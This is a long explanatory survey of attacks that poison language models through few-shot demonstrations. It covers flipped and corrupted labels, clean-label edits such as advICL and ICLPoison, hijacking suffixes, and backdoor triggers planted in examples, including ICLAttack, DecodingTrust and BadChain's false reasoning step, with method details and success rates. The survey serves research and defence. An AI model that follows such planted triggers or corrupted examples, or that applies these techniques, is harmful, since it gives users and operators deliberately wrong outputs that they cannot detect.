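# In-context learning as inference-time poisoning of language models

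## Learning from a prompt, and the two classic kinds of attack

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to learn a task or a habit from examples in the text it receives, with no change to the model itself. A programmer can often get a model to sort complaints or reformat addresses in a particular way by giving it a handful of sample inputs and outputs. But an attacker who can write or alter the examples may be able to teach the model wrong answers, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a certain phrase appears, or a habit of complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. Security researchers have had names for attacks on learning systems since the 2000s, but those names assume that a system finishes learning before it is used, whereas a language model that reads examples in its prompt seems to learn while it is being used.

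### How a model learns from its prompt

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model predicts its training text well. The weights normally stay fixed after training. Running the trained model is called "inference", and the text it receives then is the prompt. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once.

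Before 2020, the usual way to adapt a model to a new task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a large enough model could often perform a new task without fine-tuning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, each task entirely through the prompt, which held some worked examples, called demonstrations or shots, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. A prompt with several demonstrations is "few-shot", a prompt with one is "one-shot", and a prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot".

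One test of GPT-3 was correcting grammar. The prompt opened with a line marked as poor English, "I eated the purple berries", and a line marked as good English, "I ate the purple berries". GPT-3 then had to supply the good version of further faulty sentences. Given "Mary arranged for, in St. Louis, John to rent a house cheap", it produced "Mary arranged for John to rent a house in St. Louis". This fixed the word order but dropped "cheap", which changed the meaning. The model had to infer the task from the earlier pairs and the two line markings alone.

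More demonstrations generally helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions, down to 125 million weights, and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened with model size.

Brown and colleagues described an outer loop, in which training sets the model's weights, and an inner loop, in which the model uses those fixed weights to adapt to a particular prompt. They called the inner loop "in-context learning". They left open whether the model learns anything new in this loop or only recognises a task from its training, and theorists still disagree. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) nonetheless treats in-context learning as learning that happens during inference.

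Prompts can now hold far more examples. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens, enough for between 10 and 100 demonstrations. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly 500 times as much. Thousands of demonstrations of the length that Brown and colleagues used would fit.

### The parts of a chat prompt

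When a person talks to a chatbot, the prompt is a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. (Other descriptions often merge the system and developer roles, so that "system prompt" means the application builder's instructions.) Assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies, and tool messages hold the output of programs the model has called, such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an August 2026 update to the document, but the announced changes do not concern the roles.

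When instructions conflict, their roles decide which takes priority, with system above developer and developer above user. Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. But the application assigns these roles, so a message's role does not prove where its words came from. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, even though its API reference describes messages in that role as "presumed to have been generated by the model". A developer can therefore invent both a question and its answer and present them as an earlier conversation to serve as a demonstration. This is an ordinary way to write few-shot prompts.

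The ranking also applies only to instructions, so it doesn't cover a demonstration that contains none and just shows a pattern the model may continue. The roles don't physically separate different kinds of text either, since everything reaches the model as one stream. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

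### Measuring how far examples move a model

The most direct measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the response the attacker wants. A finer measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that response. A model gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. The NLL is minus the natural logarithm of that product. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25:

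probability = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1

NLL = −ln(0.1) ≈ 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30

If extra demonstrations raise the probability of the response from 0.1 to 0.4, the NLL falls to about 0.92. A lower NLL means a more likely response, and zero means certainty. The measure is most useful for responses that almost never occur. When a probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the NLL drops from 13.8 to 6.9. A tester who sampled fifty responses before the change and fifty after would most likely see no successes either time.

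### The spam filter and its attackers

The vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes from research on simpler software than language models. In the 2000s, security researchers studied SpamBayes, a spam filter that gives each word a spam score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter scores a new message by combining the scores of its words. Such filters periodically retrain on newly received mail.

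*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed three axes for classifying attacks on machine learning systems, and *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) refined them. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which affect learning through control over training data, from exploratory attacks, which don't affect learning but exploit mistakes the trained system already makes. The second, security violation, is the kind of damage done. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, and an availability attack makes the system unusable, typically by causing it to block harmless things. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few messages, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any success within a broad class. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack.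 *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) later added a third kind of security violation, the privacy violation, in which an attacker extracts confidential information from the learner.

The 2010 paper illustrates influence and violation with four schemes against a spam filter:

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: the mailbox becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|
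| **Causative** | Send harmless mail that shares its words with a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter admits the campaign | Send mail full of everyday words, so that the retrained filter blocks everyday mail |
| **Exploratory** | Reword or disguise spam so that the existing filter misses it | Forge the victim's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and angry replies bury the real mail |

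In a familiar exploratory attack, a spammer swaps telltale words for less common synonyms, or pads the message with words typical of ordinary mail. The filter's scores don't change, but they give the wrong result for this message. These edits can garble the advertisement, so it may sell less. Huang and colleagues noted that the attacks spammers were known to use against working filters tended to be exploratory.

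A causative attack takes more patience. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell them apart. After training on the innocent message as legitimate mail, the filter is more likely to let the pitch through. The spammer must make sure the filter retrains before the campaign begins.

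That example is hypothetical, but the same researchers ran causative availability attacks on SpamBayes. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing an entire word list. The filter trains on them as spam, which slightly raises the spam score of every word on the list. After training on an inbox of about 1,000 messages with no attack, the filter recognised 97% of legitimate mail. When attack emails made up 1% of the training mail, or roughly ten messages, that share fell to 66% with an English dictionary and to 47% with a list of words common on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. With an idealised optimal attack, it fell to 4.6%. The attack emails were unwanted, so the label "spam" was correct, and the damage came only from their contents.

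A targeted version of the attack also worked. The attacker tries to make the filter block one particular future email, perhaps a competitor's, by filling the attack messages with guesses at its words. At the same 1% contamination, the filter still classified 78% of target emails correctly when the attacker guessed a tenth of their words, but only 5.8% when the attacker guessed half.

Barreno and colleagues also described the distinction as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure *H*, which produces a classifier *f* = *H*(*X*) from training data *X*. The classifier is then scored on its errors on a later set of messages *E*. In the exploratory game, the attacker shapes only *E*, perhaps with some knowledge of *f*. In the causative game, the attacker also shapes *X*, and through it the classifier. The 2010 paper cites a proof by Kearns and Li (1993) that, in general, an attacker with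 arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can keep a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 1%, slightly less than 1% of the examples is enough. Barreno and colleagues found it hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful if the attacker controlled all of the data. That much control is ordinary in a prompt, because one person often writes every demonstration.

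### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

"Poisoning" and "evasion" are now the more common terms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studies a widely used type of classifier, defines poisoning as a causative attack in which the attacker injects specially crafted points into the training data. The attacker seldom has access to an existing database but can often contribute to a new one, for instance when defenders collect malware samples from public websites. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning by its timing, as interference with a model during training, whether through the data or the training process. Evasion takes place after deployment, when the attacker modifies an input so that the model gets it wrong, as the spammer does by rewording a message.

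A backdoor attack combines the two kinds. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns to behave normally unless an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, and then to do what the attacker has chosen. In an image, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels. In an email, it might be an odd phrase that gets any message past the filter. A good trigger is rare in ordinary use, because frequent misbehaviour would reveal the backdoor. Because the attacker has to plant the behaviour during training and later put the trigger into an input, Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data.

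These definitions are easier to apply to a spam filter, which trains on one set of messages and then judges another, than to demonstrations in a prompt, which may come from several sources. A user can type them into a message. An application developer can put them in the system prompt or write them as invented assistant replies, and may have copied them from someone else's collection. They can also come from a third party who never uses the application. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database or the web when a question comes in and adds what it finds to the prompt. Anyone who can edit one of those documents can therefore add text to the prompt.

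The demonstrations arrive when the model is already in use and its weights no longer change, so by timing, an attack through them is evasion. But the attack also looks like poisoning, because the model's answers to later questions in the same prompt depend on what it has picked up from the demonstrations, much as the filter's verdicts depend on the mail it trained on. In the notation of the 2010 game, a demonstration reaches the model along with *E* but has the same function as *X*.

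## Wrong labels and corrupted examples

If demonstrations act like training data, wrong labels in a prompt should damage a model's answers much as mislabelled mail damages a spam filter. Changing labels is the simplest attack for anyone who can edit the examples. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether it works.

### How much the labels matter

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion. With 16 demonstrations per prompt, random labels lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. Models still did better with demonstrations whose labels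 were all wrong than with no demonstrations. This held even for GPT-J (6 billion weights), although it scored nearly 10 points lower on classification with all-wrong labels than with correct ones.

Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that had to produce the label themselves. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of the prompt. On this view, the model can already judge sentiment, and an attacker who scrambles the labels changes little.

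A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reported large effects. The researchers flipped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The test questions kept their true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. Averaged over several two-way tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer it gave with correct labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance.

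The two experiments altered the labels differently. In a two-way task, random labels are right about half the time and contain no rule to learn, while flipped labels are all wrong but follow a consistent rule. The models also differed. The largest that Min and colleagues tested was the original GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues found dropped to about 50% accuracy with flipped labels, but not clearly below. They counted this as a failure to override what the model had learned in training. But 50% on a two-way task is no better than guessing, so an attacker who only wanted to make the classifier useless would have fully succeeded.

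A model's training, as well as its size, affects how easily wrong labels mislead it. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM more resistant. The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing, even with every label flipped. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes a further kind of training that makes a model treat labels as arbitrary symbols. Instruction tuning had removed the ability to follow flipped labels, and symbol tuning restored it on some datasets. Training that makes a model better at learning unusual tasks from a prompt may therefore also make it easier to mislead.

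### A few flipped labels in a sentiment prompt

A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a restaurant chain uses a language model to sort customer reviews. The prompt has eight demonstrations, four complaints labelled "negative" and four compliments labelled "positive". A new review reads, "The soup was cold and nobody came to take it back." Without the demonstrations, the model gives "negative" a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

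Suppose also that each complaint in the prompt multiplies the odds of "negative" by some number *w* if its label is "negative", and divides them by *w* if its label is "positive". The compliments have no effect on this review. If an attacker flips the labels of *f* of the four complaints, then:

odds of "negative" = 9 × *w*^(4 − 2*f*)

| Complaints with flipped labels | Probability of "negative", *w* = 2 | Probability of "negative", *w* = 3 |
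|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 10% |

With two labels flipped, the demonstrations cancel out and the model falls back on its own judgement, which is good. Random labels have roughly this effect on average. With all four flipped, the demonstrations agree with one another and outweigh that judgement, by a larger margin in a model that gives them more weight. Real models don't follow this formula, and some change their answers much more abruptly, but it shows why consistently wrong labels can do harm that labels wrong half the time don't.

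### Where the wrong answer forms

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the next token. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the model's last decoding step to the hidden states of earlier layers to find where false demonstrations take effect. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer.

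One study tested 11 models on 14 datasets, mostly with up to 40 demonstrations. The false demonstrations swapped the class labels consistently, so in a news-sorting task every sports story might be labeled "business". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct and half were swapped. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations assigned, so it was copying the false rule and not just making random errors.

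In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false demonstrations. It diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers, then kept rising with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. For GPT-J, the divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Disabling every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's accuracy with false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered its accuracy with correct ones only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Disabling just the attention heads in those layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, had nearly the same effect, while disabling the layers' other components did almost nothing.

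Halawi and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. In a toy task, the prompt labelled several vegetables "sport" and then asked about "beet". Some heads in late layers attended to the label after each earlier vegetable and made "sport" more likely as the answer. They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most, about 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. Across the 14 datasets, this shrank the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped.

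These heads therefore cause some of the errors, but more than 60% of the gap remained after they were removed. The evidence is also clearest for GPT-J, where disabling late layers gained about 10 points, compared with 2.7 for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model was given eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then asked about items from the other class. The correct answer could be read from layers 9 to 11 nearly every time, but accuracy had dropped to zero by layer 14.

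### Edits that leave the labels correct

Security researchers call poisoned examples dirty-label if their labels are wrong and clean-label if their labels are correct. A person who checks the prompt can easily spot a dirty-label example such as a complaint labelled "positive". A clean-label attacker changes only the example text, ideally so slightly that a reader mistakes the changes for typos or ordinary word choices.

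*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack of this kind called advICL. The attacker can edit the text of the demonstrations but not their labels or the user's question, and can see only the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The method ranks the words in the demonstrations by importance. For each word, it tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters or substituting another word, and keeps whichever change most reduces the probability of the correct answer. A separate program checks that each edited demonstration stays close in meaning to the original.

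In one case, LLaMA-7B correctly classified an article about a footballer as "Athlete", with a probability of 89%. The demonstrations in the prompt were about a river, a plant, a frog and a rock record. After a handful of small errors in the demonstrations, such as a misspelt "River" and a repeated "plant", the model's top answer became "Artist", at 48%, even though the article about the footballer was unchanged.

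On this 14-way task, advICL cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 77.8% to 1.8% with eight demonstrations and from 71.0% to 28.8% with one. On SST-2, a widely used dataset for classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, eight demonstrations cut accuracy from 92.2% to 40.2% under the same attack. Wang and colleagues concluded that more demonstrations make a model less robust. They corrupted every demonstration they could, however, so the larger drop may instead occur because a longer prompt gives the attacker more places to edit.

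This version of advICL tailors its edits to one question with a known answer, which few real attackers could do. So Wang and colleagues also searched for edits that would mislead the model on 15 sample questions at once, then tested them on questions not used in the search. Accuracy fell from 78.6% to 21.7% on the 14-way task and from 93.7% to 55.3% on SST-2. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 57.7%.

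*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows less. In its attack, ICLPoison, the victim keeps a pool of labelled examples and draws a few at random for each prompt. The attacker can edit part of the pool but doesn't know which model the victim uses, what the questions will be, or how many examples go into a prompt. Without a known question and answer to target, the attacker tries to disturb the model's hidden states.

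Write *h_l*(*x*) for the hidden state at layer *l*, taken at the last token of a prompt that contains example *x* and a stand-in question. For an edited example *x′*, ICLPoison defines the distortion as:

*D*(*x*, *x′*) = min over all layers *l* of ‖ *h_l*(*x*)/‖*h_l*(*x*)‖ − *h_l*(*x′*)/‖*h_l*(*x′*)‖ ‖

Dividing each hidden state by its length puts all the layers on the same scale. The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The attacker looks for the edit that makes *D* as large as possible. Because *D* is the smallest distance at any layer, a good edit has to shift the hidden states at every layer. He and colleagues chose this measure after finding that random noise added directly to hidden states did more harm across all layers than in a single one.

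The attacker computes *D* on a freely available model and can make at most five changes to each example, of one of three types:

- **Words.** Delete each word in turn to see how much the hidden states move, pick the five most influential words, and replace each with the synonym that gives the largest distortion.
- **Characters.** Do the same with single letters, digits or punctuation marks.
- **Suffixes.** Add up to five tokens at the end of the example, choosing each one to increase the distortion.

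He et al. tested prompts of five examples on five classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy across the datasets after the attacker has edited the whole pool.

| Model | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 66.2% | 51.8% | 13.7% | 18.3% | 14.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 72.3% | 57.9% | 15.5% | 21.9% | 15.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 68.1% | 54.8% | 13.1% | 17.7% | 14.0% |
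| GPT-J-6B | 64.5% | 55.6% | 12.9% | 16.2% | 11.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0% | 74.5% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The very low scores for the four open models may overstate the attack's strength, because the attacker built those edits on the same model the victim used and so knew more than the scenario allows. When the attacker built the edits on Llama2-7B instead, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost roughly 10 to 15 points. Open models attacked through Llama2-7B lost over 30 points on SST-2, so size may explain part of GPT-4's resistance.

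The open models also scored well below chance. On SST-2, Llama2-7B got 18.5% right after the synonym edits, while guessing between "positive" and "negative" would get 50%. Nothing in *D* favours a particular wrong answer, so the model may often have replied with neither label. He and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether this happened or the model systematically swapped the two labels.

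The random-label results of He et al. also limit how far the finding of Min et al. extends. He et al. report that random labels reduce accuracy by less than 7%, but among their datasets this holds only for SST-2. On a four-way emotion task, random labels lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by almost 30 points.

An attacker who can edit only part of the pool can still lower a model's accuracy. With 10% of the examples poisoned, Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by more than 7%, and with 20% it fell by 15%. With random selection, a prompt of five examples has a 41% chance of containing at least one poisoned example when 10% of the pool is poisoned (1 − 0.9⁵), and a 67% chance when 20% is (1 − 0.8⁵).

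### Lower accuracy or one chosen answer

ICLPoison and advICL make a model give wrong answers without aiming for any particular one. In the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call such attacks untargeted, indiscriminate or availability attacks, although Barreno and colleagues put "indiscriminate" and "availability" on separate axes. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong result, and is called a hijacking attack when the attacker alters demonstrations to force one specific output.

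A rival who wants to make the review system worthless would flip the labels of both complaints and compliments in the restaurant prompt. A branch manager who wants complaints to disappear would flip only the labels of complaints. The system would still label compliments correctly, so a quick check with a few positive reviews would not reveal the problem.

Flipping all four complaints would also leave eight demonstrations with the same label, "positive". Liu tested this arrangement on six models with up to 8 billion weights, none of them instruction-tuned, and accuracy on items of the other class fell to 12% or less in every model. In a task with the labels "cat" and "dog", Qwen3-8B still labelled 42% of dogs correctly when seven of eight demonstrations had the label "cat", but none when all eight did. Liu suggests that a model treats the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible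 answers. A single correctly labelled complaint might therefore protect the restaurant more than the smooth formula above predicts.

Eight identical labels would look suspicious to anyone who read the prompt. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that forces a single answer while leaving every label correct. The attacker publishes a model or service and writes the demonstrations in its system prompt, where users can't see them. The attacker also has full access to the model, including its gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. The attack adds a few tokens to the end of each demonstration and needs no trigger in the user's question. To choose these tokens, the attacker uses the gradients to find possible replacements and repeatedly keeps the ones that make the target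 answer more likely.

With "positive" as the target label and eight demonstrations from SST-2, LLaMA3.1-8b labelled 100% of positive reviews correctly and 0% of negative ones. With clean demonstrations, it labelled 97.4% and 81.0% correctly. On an evenly balanced test, the hijacked model would score 50% overall, the same as random guessing, so testers can detect the attack only by scoring each class separately. The attack was weaker with fewer demonstrations. With two, the model still labelled 73.4% of negative reviews correctly. The added tokens also worked when Zhou and colleagues attached them to other demonstrations, so the attacker doesn't need to search for new tokens for every prompt.

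The attack by Zhou and colleagues requires access to the model's internals and control of the system prompt, and the one by Wang and colleagues requires access to the model's output scores. ICLPoison requires only write access to some of the examples, which is the most realistic of the three conditions.

### Tests on newer models

Small open models released since then still lose accuracy when labels are wrong. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% when all eight labels were flipped. A single flipped label lowered its accuracy on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points.

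Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ. The accuracy figures are less absolute, with Llama adopting the flipped label for about half of the reviews.

Whether models can learn flipped labels from examples seems to depend on the task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that several small models, including some without the usual transformer design, learned consistently flipped labels on text classification tasks and improved with more examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), however, a model using in-context learning alone did very badly when it had to answer "No" if a series of steps led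 back to the start and "Yes" if it didn't. Fine-tuned models did much better.

Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably protect it from bad examples. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested demonstrations with worked solutions, some of which had faulty reasoning or wrong final answers. Four or five bad examples made little difference, but with 40 examples of faulty reasoning, accuracy on date questions and school mathematics fell by about half. An 8-billion-parameter model also followed flipped labels on some tasks when it reasoned step by step, despite earlier claims that small models could not.

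Prompts can also influence reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested seven cues that might sway a model's answer, including misleading few-shot examples. The reasoning models acknowledged the cues' influence more often than ordinary models did. When a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer changed the model's choice, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the remark 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Such acknowledgements make manipulation easier for a reader to notice, but the model had still changed its answer.

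*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that when a false passage contradicted what the models had learned in training, the reasoning model R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 each followed the passage in 78% of cases. This is only indirect evidence about corrupted demonstrations, because the test used false passages rather than examples with wrong labels.

The most recent direct test, Bodner's *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), examined labelling mistakes rather than attacks. It studied commercial classification models, which receive a text and a set of possible labels and estimate how likely each label is. For every question, Bodner's program searched a pool for the most similar labelled examples and added them to the request. When 30% of the pool had plausible but wrong labels, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on one model, Jev, and by an average of 12.6 points on six others, including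 one from OpenAI based on gpt-6-luna. Four of the six did worse than with no examples. With 10% wrong labels, the examples still raised Jev's accuracy by 8.1 points. The chat version of gpt-6-luna was also vulnerable on the one dataset where Bodner tested it.

Bodner also compared mislabelling an example with deleting it. Deletion lowered the score by 13.1 points less than mislabelling did, so most of the harm came from the false label and not from the loss of a good example. Scores fell further when all the mislabelled examples had the same wrong label instead of several different ones, by 13.8 points for Jev and by 2.8 to 10.1 points for the six other models. An attacker could deliberately use a single wrong label, whereas ordinary labelling mistakes would follow this pattern only by accident.

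## Hidden triggers planted in the examples

Scoring each class separately exposes the hijacking attack by Zhou and colleagues, but it would miss a backdoor, because inputs without the trigger still get correct answers. In the restaurant example, suppose the prompt's author adds "We came on a Tuesday" to the end of two of the four complaints and keeps their "negative" labels. The model may then follow a rule, found only in the prompt, that this sentence means "negative". It would label a glowing review that ends with the sentence as negative, but label all other reviews normally.

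### Two places for the trigger

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) called this attack ICLAttack in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* and tested it on open models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters. They altered four to six of the roughly 10 to 12 demonstrations in each prompt. In the first variant, they added a bland sentence about watching a 3D movie to the end of some demonstrations that had the target label, and later to the end of the test query.

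The second variant changes the template, the fixed wording that joins each text to its label, and leaves the texts themselves alone. Ordinary examples might have "It was" before the label, while altered ones have "This sentence was". The attacker also puts the user's query into the altered template, so the user's own words need no trigger.

Both variants are clean-label, so the only visible signs are an out-of-place sentence or a small inconsistency in wording, either of which could pass for careless editing.

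The table gives results on SST-2 movie reviews with "negative" as the target label. Success is the share of positive reviews that the model labelled "negative" when the trigger was present. Clean accuracy is the model's score on ordinary reviews.

| Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Trigger sentence: clean accuracy | Trigger sentence: success | Changed template: clean accuracy | Changed template: success |
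|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.9% | 88.0% | 98.7% | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 91.2% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| OPT-13B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 90.2% | 100% |
| OPT-30B | 94.5% | 94.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| OPT-66B | 92.9% | 93.4% | 98.2% | 94.3% | 81.9% |
| Falcon-180B | 93.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 95.1% | 80.8% |

The attack barely changed accuracy on clean inputs, and larger models were little better protected. The altered demonstrations caused the effect. When Zhao and colleagues put the trigger sentence in the query but used ordinary demonstrations, the attack succeeded between 1% and 3% of the time on the three smallest OPT models.

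The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger's position. On OPT-6.7B, the success rate was 99.8% with the trigger sentence at the end of each text, 36.2% at the start and 19.8% at random positions. The model had apparently learned something narrower than "this sentence means negative". A trigger at the end comes just before the label, so the model may have copied the word that followed the same phrase earlier. Halawi and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-J that do this. The changed template also sits just before the label. In one sample prompt, the altered complaint is labelled "bad", while an unaltered complaint is labelled "negative".

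### Triggers with wrong labels

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested dirty-label triggers. Each prompt contained 16 movie reviews, and the target label was "positive". The trigger was either a nonsense word or a neutral sentence.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5, word | GPT-4, word | GPT-3.5, sentence | GPT-4, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reviews; 8 get the trigger and the label "positive" | 17% | 11% | 9% | 38% |
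| Negative reviews only; 8 get the trigger and the label "positive" | 30% | 89% | 22% | 97% |
| Random reviews; all 16 get the trigger and the label "positive" | 55% | 71% | 34% | 73% |

When the eight altered examples were chosen at random, many were already positive, so their new labels taught the model nothing. Choosing only negative reviews made every altered label wrong, and only the trigger distinguished the examples labelled "positive" from the other negative reviews. GPT-4 then followed the hidden rule almost every time but still labelled 95% of clean reviews correctly.

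When all 16 examples had the trigger, they also all had the same label. Liu's smaller models almost always gave that label in this situation, but GPT-4 still scored at least 94% on clean reviews, whichever trigger the examples contained. GPT-3.5 dropped to 76% when the trigger was the nonsense word. GPT-4 was also better at picking up subtle triggers. When all 16 examples used a biblical writing style as the trigger, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-4 and 29% on GPT-3.5.

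*DecodingTrust* concludes that altered examples have more influence when they are close to the query, but its figures suggest the opposite. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 86% on GPT-4 when the eight altered examples came first, compared with 6% and 45% when they came last.

An attacker can also state the rule outright by adding a description of the trigger and its target label to the instructions. In the weakest arrangement, this raised the attack's success on GPT-4 from 11% to 100%. The model is then following a conditional instruction and doesn't have to infer anything from examples. Some later work on "inference-time backdoors" includes attacks of this kind. *STAR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect them, uses a prompt with an instruction to multiply the final answer by 2.1 whenever a certain string appears.

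### A false step in the reasoning

Changing only the answers in the examples does little to mislead a model on mathematics problems, because it works out each answer step by step. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore alters the steps. Its demonstrations are worked solutions, a format known as chain-of-thought prompting. Some have a trigger in the question and an extra step at the end of the solution, such as multiplying the result by 2.1, which changes the final answer. When a new question contains the trigger, the model tends to solve it as usual and then add the false step.

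Across six sets of mathematics, common-sense and letter-manipulation questions, the attack's average success rate was 76.6% on Llama 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM 2 and 97.0% on GPT-4. Changing the answers without adding the false step never worked more than 18.3% of the time. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 what the trigger phrase meant, it usually described the phrase as a signal for an extra operation. When the demonstrations lacked the false step, its answers gave the phrase no significant role.

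These averages count responses that contain the false step. Fewer responses reached the attacker's intended answer, because the model first has to solve the problem correctly. On MATH, a set of difficult problems, a phrase trigger made GPT-4 add the step 95% of the time but reach the intended answer 48% of the time. For Llama 2, the figures were 89% and 7%.

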